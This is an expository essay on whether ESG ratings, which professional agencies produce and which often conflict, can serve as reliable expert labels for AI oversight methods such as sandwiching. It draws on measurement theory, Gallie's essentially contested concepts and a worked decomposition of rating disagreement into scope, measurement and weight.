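# Can expert labels anchor AI oversight when experts disagree? The evidence from ESG ratings

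## ESG ratings, expert labels and the oversight of AI systems

An ESG rating, also called a sustainability rating, is a score for a company's environmental, social and governance performance. Specialised agencies produce these scores, and investors use them to decide where to put their money. Several agencies often rate the same company, and their scores can differ widely. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies on a common scale, where zero is the average company and each point is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A score of +1.5 from the agency Sustainalytics puts a company in the top tenth of those it rates, but some companies with that score are below average at another agency. Berg and colleagues chose Sustainalytics for this illustration because, of the six agencies, its ratings agree best with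 the others'.

A developer who trains an AI system to rate companies on ESG would naturally check its ratings against those of professionals. But if Sustainalytics rates a company near the top and another agency rates it much lower, a system that also rates it near the top passes when checked against Sustainalytics and fails when checked against the other agency. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which agency to use as the standard.

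Developers are already building systems and tests of this kind. *ESG-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure how often language models invent facts when answering questions about long company sustainability reports. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) presents an AI agent for ESG analysis and a benchmark in which four language models act as judges. Its developers validated the judges by correlating the judges' average score with human scores. In *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that people and language models together build benchmark datasets for evaluating each rating agency's method. Someone would then have to defend the criteria behind the benchmark, so the proposal shifts the problem of the answer key from the ratings to the benchmark but doesn't solve it.

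Language models cannot simply replace the experts either. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave major language models surveys that other researchers had put to professional and retail investors. The investors' views varied widely, while the models' answers were highly uniform and strongly favourable to ESG. Several models may therefore agree on a company's rating because they share a leaning, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rating is right.

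### How an agency makes a rating

ESG ratings date from the 1980s, when they served a small clientele that included faith-based organisations. As sustainable investing grew, financial data companies bought many of the early agencies. For instance, MSCI bought the American agency KLD in 2010, and Moody's and S&P Global, both better known for credit ratings, each bought an ESG agency in 2019. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies: KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics.

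Banks, investment firms and insurers use ESG ratings as a reference for how sustainable a company is, or for the sustainability risks it faces. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG rating activities, describes agencies selling ratings to investors, who use them to guide their investments, and to companies, which use them to assess risks and opportunities in their own operations. Berg and colleagues describe only sales to investors, and conclude that ESG ratings avoid a problem with credit ratings, where the rated company pays and can shop around for the most lenient agency. That conclusion holds less well for agencies that sell to the companies they rate.

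The process has four steps, and an agency starts by choosing its topics. All six agencies cover energy, water, supply chains, and health and safety, among others, but only three cover taxes and only three cover lobbying.

The rating agency then records indicators, which are single data points about a company, such as its staff turnover. Moody's ESG uses 38 indicators and Refinitiv uses 282. The lists differ even on a single topic. For water, Refinitiv records discharges, recycling and total use, Sustainalytics records how intensively a company uses water and its programmes for managing water, and MSCI has one indicator for the management of water stress. Much of the data comes from companies' own disclosures, which are often voluntary. When a company has not released a figure, such as the number of women in management, agencies look for a proxy that may not match the facts, as Florian Berg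 explains in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*.

The indicators for a topic then yield a score for that topic, and in the last step the agency gives each topic a weight and adds everything up. In symbols, with C for the score on a topic and w for its weight, the rating R is

R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

with one term for every topic the agency covers. To take invented numbers, if a company's three water indicators stand at 1.2, 0.3 and 0, its water score is their average, 0.5. If water has a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.05 to the rating.

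This four-step account simplifies what the agencies do. They arrange their indicators in different hierarchies (KLD has seven main headings and MSCI has three), and most apply different rules to different industries. To make the ratings comparable, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get its category score. They then estimated the category weights that best reproduce each agency's published ratings. A simple weighted sum accounts for 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and between 90% and 99% in those of the other five agencies.

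Every step of an ESG rating requires judgement. Picking topics and setting weights are decisions about what a good company is. Even recording indicators requires someone to decide whether staff turnover or the number of labour lawsuits is the better sign of how a company treats its workers. A single score hides all of these decisions, which may be why some investors are turning to the data behind it, a shift described in Sustainability Online's *Investors increasingly look beyond ESG ratings scores, says ERM* (2026).

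The EU regulation counts something as an ESG rating only if it rests on both an established methodology and a defined ranking system, which excludes raw data and casual opinion. A rated company may see the dataset behind its rating and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result. The rules took effect on 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Rating Providers*, a web page from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, which now supervises the rating agencies directly.

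### Expert labels and scalable oversight

An expert label is a judgement by a qualified person or body that is used as the answer key for a test or as the target in training. A doctor's diagnosis or an examiner's mark can be an expert label. An ESG rating becomes one when someone uses it to train or grade an AI system.

AI developers depend on such judgements because many tasks have no other check. No formula can verify, for example, that a piece of medical advice is sound or that a company deserves a high rating. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual training process, in which a model produces outputs, people say which they prefer, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model. Testing uses judgements in much the same way, but to grade the model rather than change it.

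The arrangement works less well when the model's output draws on knowledge its judges lack. A person who cannot tell whether a program will run may reward code that merely looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. AISI describes the general idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, a second AI system might help the judge check an answer, or two copies of a strong model might argue opposite sides while the judge decides which has the better case.

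Sandwiching is a widely discussed design for testing whether a method like this works. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets it out, building on an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from an AI model that is more capable than they are at some task, but less capable than a group of experts. They must do this without the experts' help or anything the experts have written. The experts judge the results only at the end, and the method passes if the non-experts come close to the experts' standard. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then mark the result.

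The non-experts stand for humanity in a future where AI systems outperform everyone, and where no experts will be able to check the results. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods reliable enough to use without the experts, so that people can oversee systems that even the best specialists cannot check. If the experts' marks are a poor guide to which methods work, researchers may come to trust a bad one, and nobody will be able to detect the mistake later.

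The design largely assumes that the experts' marks are good. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision a model can receive, so any gap between non-experts and experts counts as a shortfall by the non-experts. In their first experiment, they replaced the experts with the existing answer keys of two question sets. AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of a model's outputs is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at the time.

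In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, on which "reasonable experts may disagree". To test oversight on fuzzy tasks, they suggest picking ones that a specialist finds easy to judge and a layperson finds hard, where "expert evaluation provides a ground truth". This restriction rules out tasks that specialists also find hard. But two specialists can both find a task easy and confidently give contradictory answers. Whoever selects the tasks would have to check for disagreement separately, by asking more than one expert.

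### The question and its test case

In a sandwiching test on ESG ratings, people with no background in finance would rate a company with help from a language model that has read the company's reports. The experimenter would then compare their rating with a professional one. An oversight method might appear to succeed when compared with Sustainalytics's rating but fail when compared with another agency's, even with the same participants, model and company.

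An analyst at either agency who has gone through a company's filings knows far more about it than a layperson. The question is whether experts' labels can settle which answer is right when the labels conflict. The reference standard is the set of labels a test scores against, while the ground truth is whatever makes a label correct or incorrect, regardless of who gave it. An experimenter can always obtain a reference standard by choosing an agency, but the raters' expertise doesn't guarantee that there is a ground truth, because two well-informed raters may mean different things by "a sustainable company".

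ESG ratings suit this question because the raters are professionals whose customers act on the results. The agencies also cover thousands of companies (MSCI alone rated 9,662 in 2014, the main year of the comparison), and their ratings are numerical, so their disagreement can be measured. Correlations between pairs of agencies range from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall in perfect step. Most importantly, the agencies gave Berg and colleagues their indicators as well as their final scores. Unlike a multiple-choice answer key, which contains only the answers, these data make it possible to trace a disagreement to the step that produced it and to measure how much of the total comes from the choice of topics, the scoring of each topic, and the weights.

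The analogy is limited because the experts in a sandwiching test are individuals who all answer one question written by the experimenter. ESG agencies are commercial organisations with their own methods, and part of what they sell is an interpretation of what ESG performance means, so some of their disagreement is closer to a difference between products than to a dispute over a fact. MSCI, for instance, scores how much each issue matters to the particular company, which none of the other five agencies explicitly measures. An investor can buy MSCI's ratings for that reason without thinking that Sustainalytics has made a mistake.

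This could affect the comparison in either direction. An agency works from a written method, which should remove some of the inconsistency a lone expert would show from one day to the next. But an experimenter can tell every expert in advance which topics count and how heavily, and nobody gave the agencies such instructions. A well-briefed panel would probably disagree less than the agencies do about topics and weights. It is harder to guess how much a briefing would reduce disagreement about the score for a single topic, such as a company's treatment of its workers.

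## What could make an expert rating correct

If one agency scores a company's treatment of its workers highly and another scores it poorly, we can conclude that at least one of them is mistaken only if there is a ground truth. For a rating, that could be any of four things: a later outcome, a hidden trait of the company, conformity to a stated rule, or a sound value judgement. Each requires different evidence to show that a rater is wrong.

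### Four kinds of ground truth

Credit ratings are the clearest example of ratings that can be checked against a later outcome. A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay, and we eventually learn whether the borrower did. A single default is little evidence that the rating was wrong, because even a safe borrower has some chance of defaulting. But if an agency gives each of a thousand borrowers a 1% chance of default, about ten should default. If a hundred do, the agency probably underestimated the risk, unless a shock such as a recession hit them all at once.

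ESG ratings have no single outcome of this kind. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, whereas ESG performance rests on "values that are diverse and evolving". Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, compared with 0.38 to 0.71 for ESG ratings. The clearer definition explains only part of this gap. Financial reporting standards have also had a century to converge, while ESG reporting is young and often voluntary. An investor could still choose an outcome, such as pollution fines over the next five years, and check ESG ratings against it. That would test how well the ratings forecast fines, but the result would be of little use to an investor who cares about lobbying.

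A rating might instead measure a hidden trait. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss traits such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly and which researchers must infer from data. They introduce the idea with a simpler quantity, a person's height:

measured height = true height + error

If errors in measuring height average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, treat an ESG rating similarly, as a company's true ESG performance plus noise. On this view, a rater is wrong when the score differs from the true value. Nobody can look that value up, so evidence of an error has to be indirect. For example, independent measures might contradict the score, or the company might not behave as its score predicts. The model also assumes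 that ESG performance is a single trait.

The third possibility is that a rating is correct if it follows a stated rule. Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between estimating and appraising. Estimating means judging how far something has the features of a given ideal. If two analysts apply an agency's method to the same data and get different numbers, one of them has made an error. However, a rating can be correct in this sense even if the method is bad.

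A rater who appraises a company, in Nagel's sense, endorses an ideal and judges the company by it, so the rating is a value judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be true or false. Even so, critics can show that a judgement depends on a false belief, or that it implies something its holder would reject. Berg, Jay and colleagues give an example of the second kind of criticism. A company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people a little better and keep the same average, a trade that most people would find unacceptable. A rater who agrees has a reason to stop using simple averages, even without learning anything new about the company.

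One ESG rating can involve all four. Investors may use it to forecast trouble. The agency presents it as a measure of how the company behaves, calculates it by a fixed method, and chooses weights that reflect a view of what matters.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable to the extent that repeated or parallel ratings agree, and valid to the extent that they capture what they are meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach define reliability by asking whether similar inputs to a measurement model, possibly at different times, yield similar outputs. They compare reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to the absence of bias. In one example, a model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model looks unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach set aside agreement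 between different raters as less relevant to the systems they study, but it is the form of reliability that matters most for ESG ratings.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about language models as judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Putting both into the height equation gives

rating = true value + bias + random error

Averaging agencies' ratings reduces random error but leaves any bias the agencies share. If a company's true score is 40 and three agencies give it 69, 70 and 71, their ratings are highly reliable but about 30 points too high. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more. Adding more profiles to the sample would make the estimate of average height more precise, but it would still be too high.

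Credit ratings were an example of this in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The leading agencies had given their top grade to many securities built from American home loans, and two or more agencies had often given the same security the same grade. Their models shared optimistic assumptions about house prices, so one agency's grade was a poor check on another's. When homeowners stopped paying, investors discovered the error and the agencies had to downgrade large numbers of these securities. ESG agencies could share a similar error for much longer, because no single event would expose it.

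Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar risk with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would give "a false sense of security", since police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

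Agreement between raters is therefore better evidence that they are right when the raters are more independent. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. If two agencies read the same company report and give similar scores for labour practices, that is mostly evidence of reliability. If an agency's score matches the results of an anonymous staff survey, that is better evidence of validity.

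The idea of validity used here comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which distinguishes four kinds. A test has predictive validity if it correlates with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity if it correlates with one measured at about the same time. It has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the subject it covers. Construct validity is needed when researchers accept no criterion or list of contents as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. They then have to set out a theory of how that quality relates to things they can observe, and test the theory's predictions. A credit rating can be judged by its predictive validity, but an overall ESG rating needs construct validity.

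Cronbach and Meehl also explain why an expert's judgement doesn't automatically qualify as the criterion. Suppose a psychologist tests whether the way people copy a pattern of dots reveals "compulsive rigidity" by comparing the results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl think that how the patient copies the dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening the blotter. Treating the psychiatrist's rating as the criterion would be justified only if someone had already shown that the psychiatrist measures rigidity well. Expert labels in a sandwiching test also need evidence that the experts measure the property in question well.

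Experts can also serve as a temporary standard. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. But observers agreed more about the readings than about their sensations, the readings revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard. In principle, a better measure could similarly replace the agencies' judgement in ESG ratings.

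That would require users to share a theory of what they are measuring. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who study aggressiveness, one of whom means open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test is valid could convince the first that it isn't. Two investors who mean different things by "sustainable" are in the same position. Even in psychology, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers test construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

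### Contested concepts and mixed claims

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compares two disputes about a picture. People who disagree over whether it is painted in oils normally agree on what "painted in oils" means. Those who disagree over whether it is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means, and examining the paint won't settle that.

Gallie invents a game similar to skittles to explain how such a dispute can be reasonable. Some teams excel at speed, others at direction or spin. There are no points or judges, and "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. Each team's supporters think their team deserves the title, and can give reasons. They are all talking about the same game, but no general principle decides between them. Gallie thinks that art, democracy and social justice work roughly this way, and he gives seven conditions for a concept to be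 essentially contested. The concept of a sustainable company clearly meets the first four.

| Gallie's condition | Does "sustainable company" meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The concept credits something with a valued achievement | Yes, in most uses |
| 2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Yes |
| 3. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Yes: agencies weight topics differently |
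| 4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes: expectations of companies keep changing |
| 5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends it against theirs | Partly |
| 6. All parties derive their use from an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop the achievement | Disputed |

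The fifth condition fits the public debate better than it fits the agencies, which can sell their different ratings side by side. People outside the industry do argue about the concept itself. Berg, Jay and colleagues cite a 2022 cover story in which *The Economist* urged financial institutions to focus on the environment, or even on carbon emissions alone.

The sixth condition is the hardest to meet, because no company or document has the authority of an original example for everyone who uses the term. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie's theory and treats this condition as the key to it, although other interpreters play it down. Gallie applies the condition fairly loosely, and for democracy he accepts a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. The ethical investing of the 1980s might serve as the original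 example for ESG, but an investor who uses ratings only to avoid financial losses has no reason to recognise its authority.

The evidence on the seventh condition is mixed. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings, partly because a standard would fix an imperfect measure in place and discourage improvements to it. This is close to Gallie's own defence of competition. But Berg and colleagues warned in *Aggregate Confusion* that conflicting ratings give companies mixed signals and may lead them to invest too little in improving their ESG performance. Gallie accepts that competition could frustrate the activity it is supposed to support.

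Gallie uses the last two conditions to separate an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one. "Sustainable company" is probably confused in at least one respect. It can mean a company that does little harm, or a company whose finances are safe from environmental and social risks. A company that legally pollutes a river does badly in the first sense but may do well in the second. An experimenter can remove this confusion by specifying which meaning they intend. The dispute over how much working conditions matter compared with emissions would remain, and an experimenter who settled it with a definition would be taking a side.

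Even without Gallie's last two conditions, "sustainable" is a contested evaluative concept, because it both describes and appraises, and competent people dispute its proper use. Other professions have such concepts too. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) applies Gallie's idea to medical education, where accreditation bodies and faculty argue about "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree.

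Philosophers call concepts that join description and evaluation "thick". "Kind" and "courageous" are thick because they both praise people and describe how they behave, whereas "good" and "right" are thin. Scientists use thick concepts too. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, since a researcher who tests it has to decide what well-being is. That decision can change the result. For example, a study she cites found that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. "Sustainable companies earn higher returns" is also a mixed claim.

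Nagel would make such claims conditional. Anyone with the method and the data can check the claim "If sustainability is what MSCI's method measures, this company is above average." Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition, and that value judgements return throughout the research, for instance when psychologists decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also argues that experts learn about values by studying facts. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutional care does to orphans. This gives experts' value judgements some authority, although she doesn't think experts should make them alone. In some cases the choice of definition makes no difference, because a claim holds on every plausible one. A company that did well on all of them would be sustainable whichever one an investor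 preferred.

### The argument from disagreement

The disagreement between ESG raters might seem to show that there is nothing for them to be right about. The argument goes like this:

1. The raters are competent.
2. They have the same evidence.
3. They still disagree about the same question.
4. Therefore, no fact makes one of them right and the other wrong.

The raters are professionals, but they may not score each topic well. Berg and colleagues found a rater effect, where an agency that gives a company a high score on one topic tends to give it high scores on others. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Campbell and Fiske treat it as a source of invalidity because the scores partly reflect the method of rating. Some companies may really be good at everything, but ordinary errors of judgement could also explain part of the disagreement.

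The second premise is false for most ESG ratings, because agencies collect different indicators. Even for carbon emissions, the data provider Trucost had to estimate 80% of its figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy, and about 95% of those for their supply chains, according to Berg, Jay and colleagues. Two agencies that estimate missing figures differently are working from different evidence.

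The third premise also often fails. If one agency counts lobbying and another doesn't, their overall ratings measure different things, and both may be correct. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about a dispute over whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants. Critics compared how often COMPAS wrongly scored Black and white defendants as high risk. Its developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were using different ideas of fairness, although they seemed to be arguing about statistics.

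Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. For example, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both record whether a company's chairperson and chief executive are different people. The answer is normally in the public record, yet the two agencies' data correlate at only 0.59. This could be because they checked on different dates, or because one gave partial credit where a former chief executive became chair. But once someone fixes the date and the wording, either one person holds both posts or two people do, so the question has a correct answer even when professionals disagree about it. The public record doesn't show whether separating the posts is good for a company, or how many points it deserves.

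A more careful supporter of the argument would claim only that the best explanation of a disagreement is sometimes that there is no fact to be right about. Suppose that all the raters use the same verified data, topics and definitions, and that their arithmetic is correct. One still prefers the company with lower emissions, and another prefers the company with safer factories. Further measurement seems unlikely to settle this. Berg, Jay and colleagues expect that ratings will still diverge if companies' disclosures become standardised, but as "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts". They think that how to combine topics into one score is a matter of preference, and that people's preferences differ.

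The best reply is that preferences about companies can be better or worse informed. A rater who gives child labour no weight because it doesn't affect profits may change their mind after learning what it does to children. Gallie describes how this can happen without a rule that decides the whole dispute. In his example, a wavering supporter of one team sees a rival play brilliantly and has good reason to switch sides. More committed supporters don't switch, but they recognise that the performance counts in the rival's favour. So people can argue rationally about a contested concept even if they will never all agree, and some ratings have better reasons behind them than others. This doesn't prove that one use of the concept is correct, and Gallie denies that any general principle could pick out the best one.

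The argument from disagreement is therefore weak when applied to ESG ratings as a whole, because the agencies don't meet its premises. It is even weaker for the facts that go into the ratings. It is most persuasive for the choice of topics and weights, where a well-informed rater may have several defensible options and some indefensible ones.

### Who is responsible for the coal?

A company's carbon emissions figure can depend on a choice about who is responsible for the emissions, even though it looks like a plain quantity in tonnes. Berg, Jay and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. A small town in Oregon gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant that can produce only one megawatt. Amazon builds a data centre nearby that also needs one megawatt, and pays a premium for the plant's entire output. The town then has to buy coal-fired electricity from the grid.

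One megawatt for a year is 8,760 megawatt-hours. This example assumes a round figure of one tonne of CO₂ per megawatt-hour of coal power. The new emissions can be assigned in two ways.

| Tonnes of CO₂ a year | Data centre | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After, counting the electricity each buys | 0 | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| After, counting what the data centre adds | 8,760 | 0 | 8,760 |

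Under current accounting practice, the data centre would report zero emissions. Berg, Jay and colleagues think this is a mistake and would assign all of the coal power to Amazon, because the town would still be running on hydropower if the data centre had never arrived. The contract doesn't affect total emissions, which would have been the same if Amazon had bought coal power from the grid and left the hydropower to the town.

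Counting purchases also has some advantages. An auditor can check a contract, whereas measuring what a company adds requires judging what would have happened without it, which is much harder when thousands of customers share a grid. The premium Amazon pays might also encourage someone to build another clean plant. Neither method accounts for the owner of the existing plant, who chose to sell.

The total of 8,760 tonnes and the data centre's role in causing it are facts. How much of that total belongs in Amazon's carbon figure depends on the accounting rule, and there are reasons for and against each rule. Once a rule is chosen, a rater can get the figure right or wrong. An experimenter who asks for "the company's emissions" without naming the rule will mark either zero or 8,760 tonnes wrong, even though a careful participant could defend either answer.

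## How far ESG raters disagree, and over what

In the Oregon example, Amazon's carbon figure is either zero or 8,760 tonnes, depending on the accounting rule. An ESG rating combines many such choices and some mistakes. Berg and colleagues measured how far apart six agencies' ratings are and estimated how much of the gap comes from their choice of topics, scores for each topic, and weights.

### The size of the disagreement

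For the 924 companies that all six agencies rated in 2014, the average pairwise correlation between the agencies' ratings is 0.54. Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG have the highest correlation, at 0.71, while KLD and MSCI agree least with the other agencies.

If ratings follow a bell curve, two agencies whose ratings correlate at 0.54 will agree about 68% of the time on which of two randomly chosen companies is better, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 62% for the least similar pair of agencies and 75% for the most similar. For credit ratings, which correlate at 0.99, it would be about 95%.

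The agencies also publish separate environmental, social and governance scores, which agree less than the overall ratings do. The average correlation is 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social and 0.30 for governance. The low governance figure is surprising, because companies have to publish a good deal about how they are run.

The 924 companies have a higher average rating than the full set of companies each agency covers, so the sample has too few poor performers. This could make the agencies seem to agree less than they do, since poor performers may be the easiest companies to agree on. However, Berg and colleagues found similar correlations when they compared each pair of agencies on all the companies both rate.

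They also report a second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which sums up the agreement among any number of raters in one figure. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if someone had shuffled the scores at random among the companies:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, researchers usually measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. Suppose this averages 0.9 for two agencies' scores of the same company and 2.0 for two scores picked at random from the whole pool. Then α = 1 − 0.9 ÷ 2.0 = 0.55. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less.

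The six agencies' ratings have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55. Krippendorff prefers values above 0.8 and treats 0.667, which ESG ratings fall short of, as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions about the true value from raters' assessments. These thresholds are conventions, and alpha adds little here to the average correlation of 0.54. Alpha almost equals the average correlation when every agency's scores have the same average and spread, which probably explains why the two figures are so close.

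A low alpha could result from six agencies making many errors in measuring the same thing, or from each agency measuring a different thing perfectly.

### Earlier and later estimates

*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?*, published by Chatterji and colleagues in 2016, had already found little agreement among six leading raters of companies' social performance, including KLD and Asset4, which later became Refinitiv's ratings. The paper distinguished between raters choosing to measure different things and raters measuring the same thing inconsistently. According to Berg and colleagues, it found that both play a role but could not determine how much each contributes, because it had only a small part of the indicators behind the ratings.

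Estimates of the average correlation depend on which agencies a study includes. MIT Sloan reported an average of 0.61, but that figure comes from an early draft of *Aggregate Confusion* that covered five agencies and left out MSCI. *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour* (2025) cites an average of 0.46 from several other studies.

MSCI's low correlations with other agencies are partly deliberate. In reply to a critical working paper, MSCI called its distinctive method a competitive advantage and pointed out that published research had found its correlations with other raters to be among the lowest. MSCI focuses on issues that could affect a firm's finances, scores each firm relative to its industry, and gives a lot of weight to the firm's exposure to risk.

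The agencies show no sign of converging quickly. *ESG Rating Disagreement and the Size of the Investable Universe* (2026) reports that correlations between pairs of six agencies' scores for listed American companies stayed low and moved within narrow bands from 2003 to 2022. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, also found fairly stable disagreement among four agencies between 2013 and 2019. But *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour* cites research in which disagreement grew over time. The studies use different agencies, companies and measures of disagreement, so their findings may not conflict.

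Since 2014, Moody's has stopped producing its own ESG scores and will use MSCI's instead, according to *Rate the Raters* (2025), a report by the sustainability consultancy ERM. The most similar pair of agencies in the 2014 data therefore no longer exists. The ratings Moody's supplies will now agree perfectly with MSCI's because they are the same ratings.

### How the decomposition works

For the decomposition, Berg and colleagues first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories. They interviewed the agencies when an indicator's description was missing or unclear. They put each indicator in exactly one category, and created a new category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator on a subject that no existing category covered. Forests, for example, began as part of biodiversity and then became a separate category.

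Only ten of the 64 categories have indicators from all six agencies. Berg and colleagues treated an indicator as its own category when no other agency had one on the same subject. Refinitiv has 42 such indicators, nearly all on economic matters such as income growth.

When an agency had no data about a company in a category, Berg and colleagues set the company's score for that category to zero. They acknowledge that this treats missing data as a sign of poor performance. They then put all the category scores on a common scale, as they had done with the ratings.

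The weights that best reproduce each agency's ratings come from a regression in which no weight can be negative. Without that restriction, the results might imply that an agency marks companies down for a good safety record.

The weights fit KLD's ratings best, at 0.99 out of 1, and MSCI's worst, at 0.79. KLD publishes no overall rating, so Berg and colleagues followed other researchers and made one by subtracting the number of a company's weaknesses from the number of its strengths. KLD's high figure is not very impressive, because the regression only had to recover that formula. MSCI's figure seems to be low because MSCI uses different weights in different industries. Within a single industry, the fit is well above 0.90.

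With scores and weights for every agency, it is possible to split the gap between two ratings of the same company. Let *a* be agency A's score for a topic and *u* the weight A gives it, and let *b* and *v* be agency B's score and weight. Let *c* be a common weight for the topic, which comes from a regression on both agencies' ratings at once. Then:

gap = A's rating − B's rating = scope + measurement + weight

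scope = Σ *ua* over topics only A covers − Σ *vb* over topics only B covers

measurement = Σ *c*(*a* − *b*) over shared topics

weight = Σ (*u* − *c*)*a* − Σ (*v* − *c*)*b* over shared topics

Σ means "add up". The scope part contains only topics that one agency leaves out. The measurement part gives both agencies the same weights, so any difference comes from their scores. The weight part is the rest of the gap.

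### A worked example

Suppose two agencies rate the same company. Agency A covers water, labour and lobbying, and agency B covers only water and labour.

| Topic | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Labour | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | −1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| **Rating** | **0.20** | | **0.10** | |

The gap between the ratings is 0.10. With a common weight of 0.45 for both water and labour, it splits as follows:

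- Scope: only A covers lobbying, which contributes 0.2 × (−1.0) = −0.20.
- Measurement: the scores differ by 1.2 on water and by −0.4 on labour, which gives 0.45 × 1.2 − 0.45 × 0.4 = +0.36.
- Weight: A's part is (0.4 − 0.45) × 1.0 = −0.05. B's part is (0.5 − 0.45) × (−0.2 + 0.4) = 0.01. Subtracting B's part from A's gives −0.06.

The three parts add up to 0.10. A thinks the company manages water very well, while B thinks it is slightly below average, but their final ratings are close because A also marks the company down for lobbying. An investor who saw only those ratings would think that the agencies nearly agree about this company.

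To get from one company to all 924, Berg and colleagues looked at how the gap varies from company to company. A part's share of the disagreement depends on how closely it moves with the whole gap:

share of scope = Cov(scope, gap) ÷ Var(gap)

Here Var is the variance, which measures how widely the gap varies, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The same formula gives the shares of measurement and weight. The three shares add up to 100% because the three parts add up to the gap.

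A share can be negative if one part tends to offset the others. Suppose two agencies give identical topic scores to each of two companies. For the first company, differences in scope add 1.0 to the gap between the ratings and differences in weight subtract 0.2, so the gap is 0.8. For the second, the signs are reversed, so the gap is −0.8. The variance of the gap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The covariance of scope with the gap is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80, so scope has a share of 125%. The covariance of weight with the gap is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16, so weight has a share of −25%. Weight's share is negative because the agencies' different weights make their ratings more alike.

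### Measurement, scope and weight

On average across the fifteen pairs, 56% of the disagreement comes from measurement, meaning that the agencies give a company different scores on topics they both cover. Scope accounts for 38% and weight for 6%. These shares vary a lot between pairs, and the pairs that include MSCI look different from the rest.

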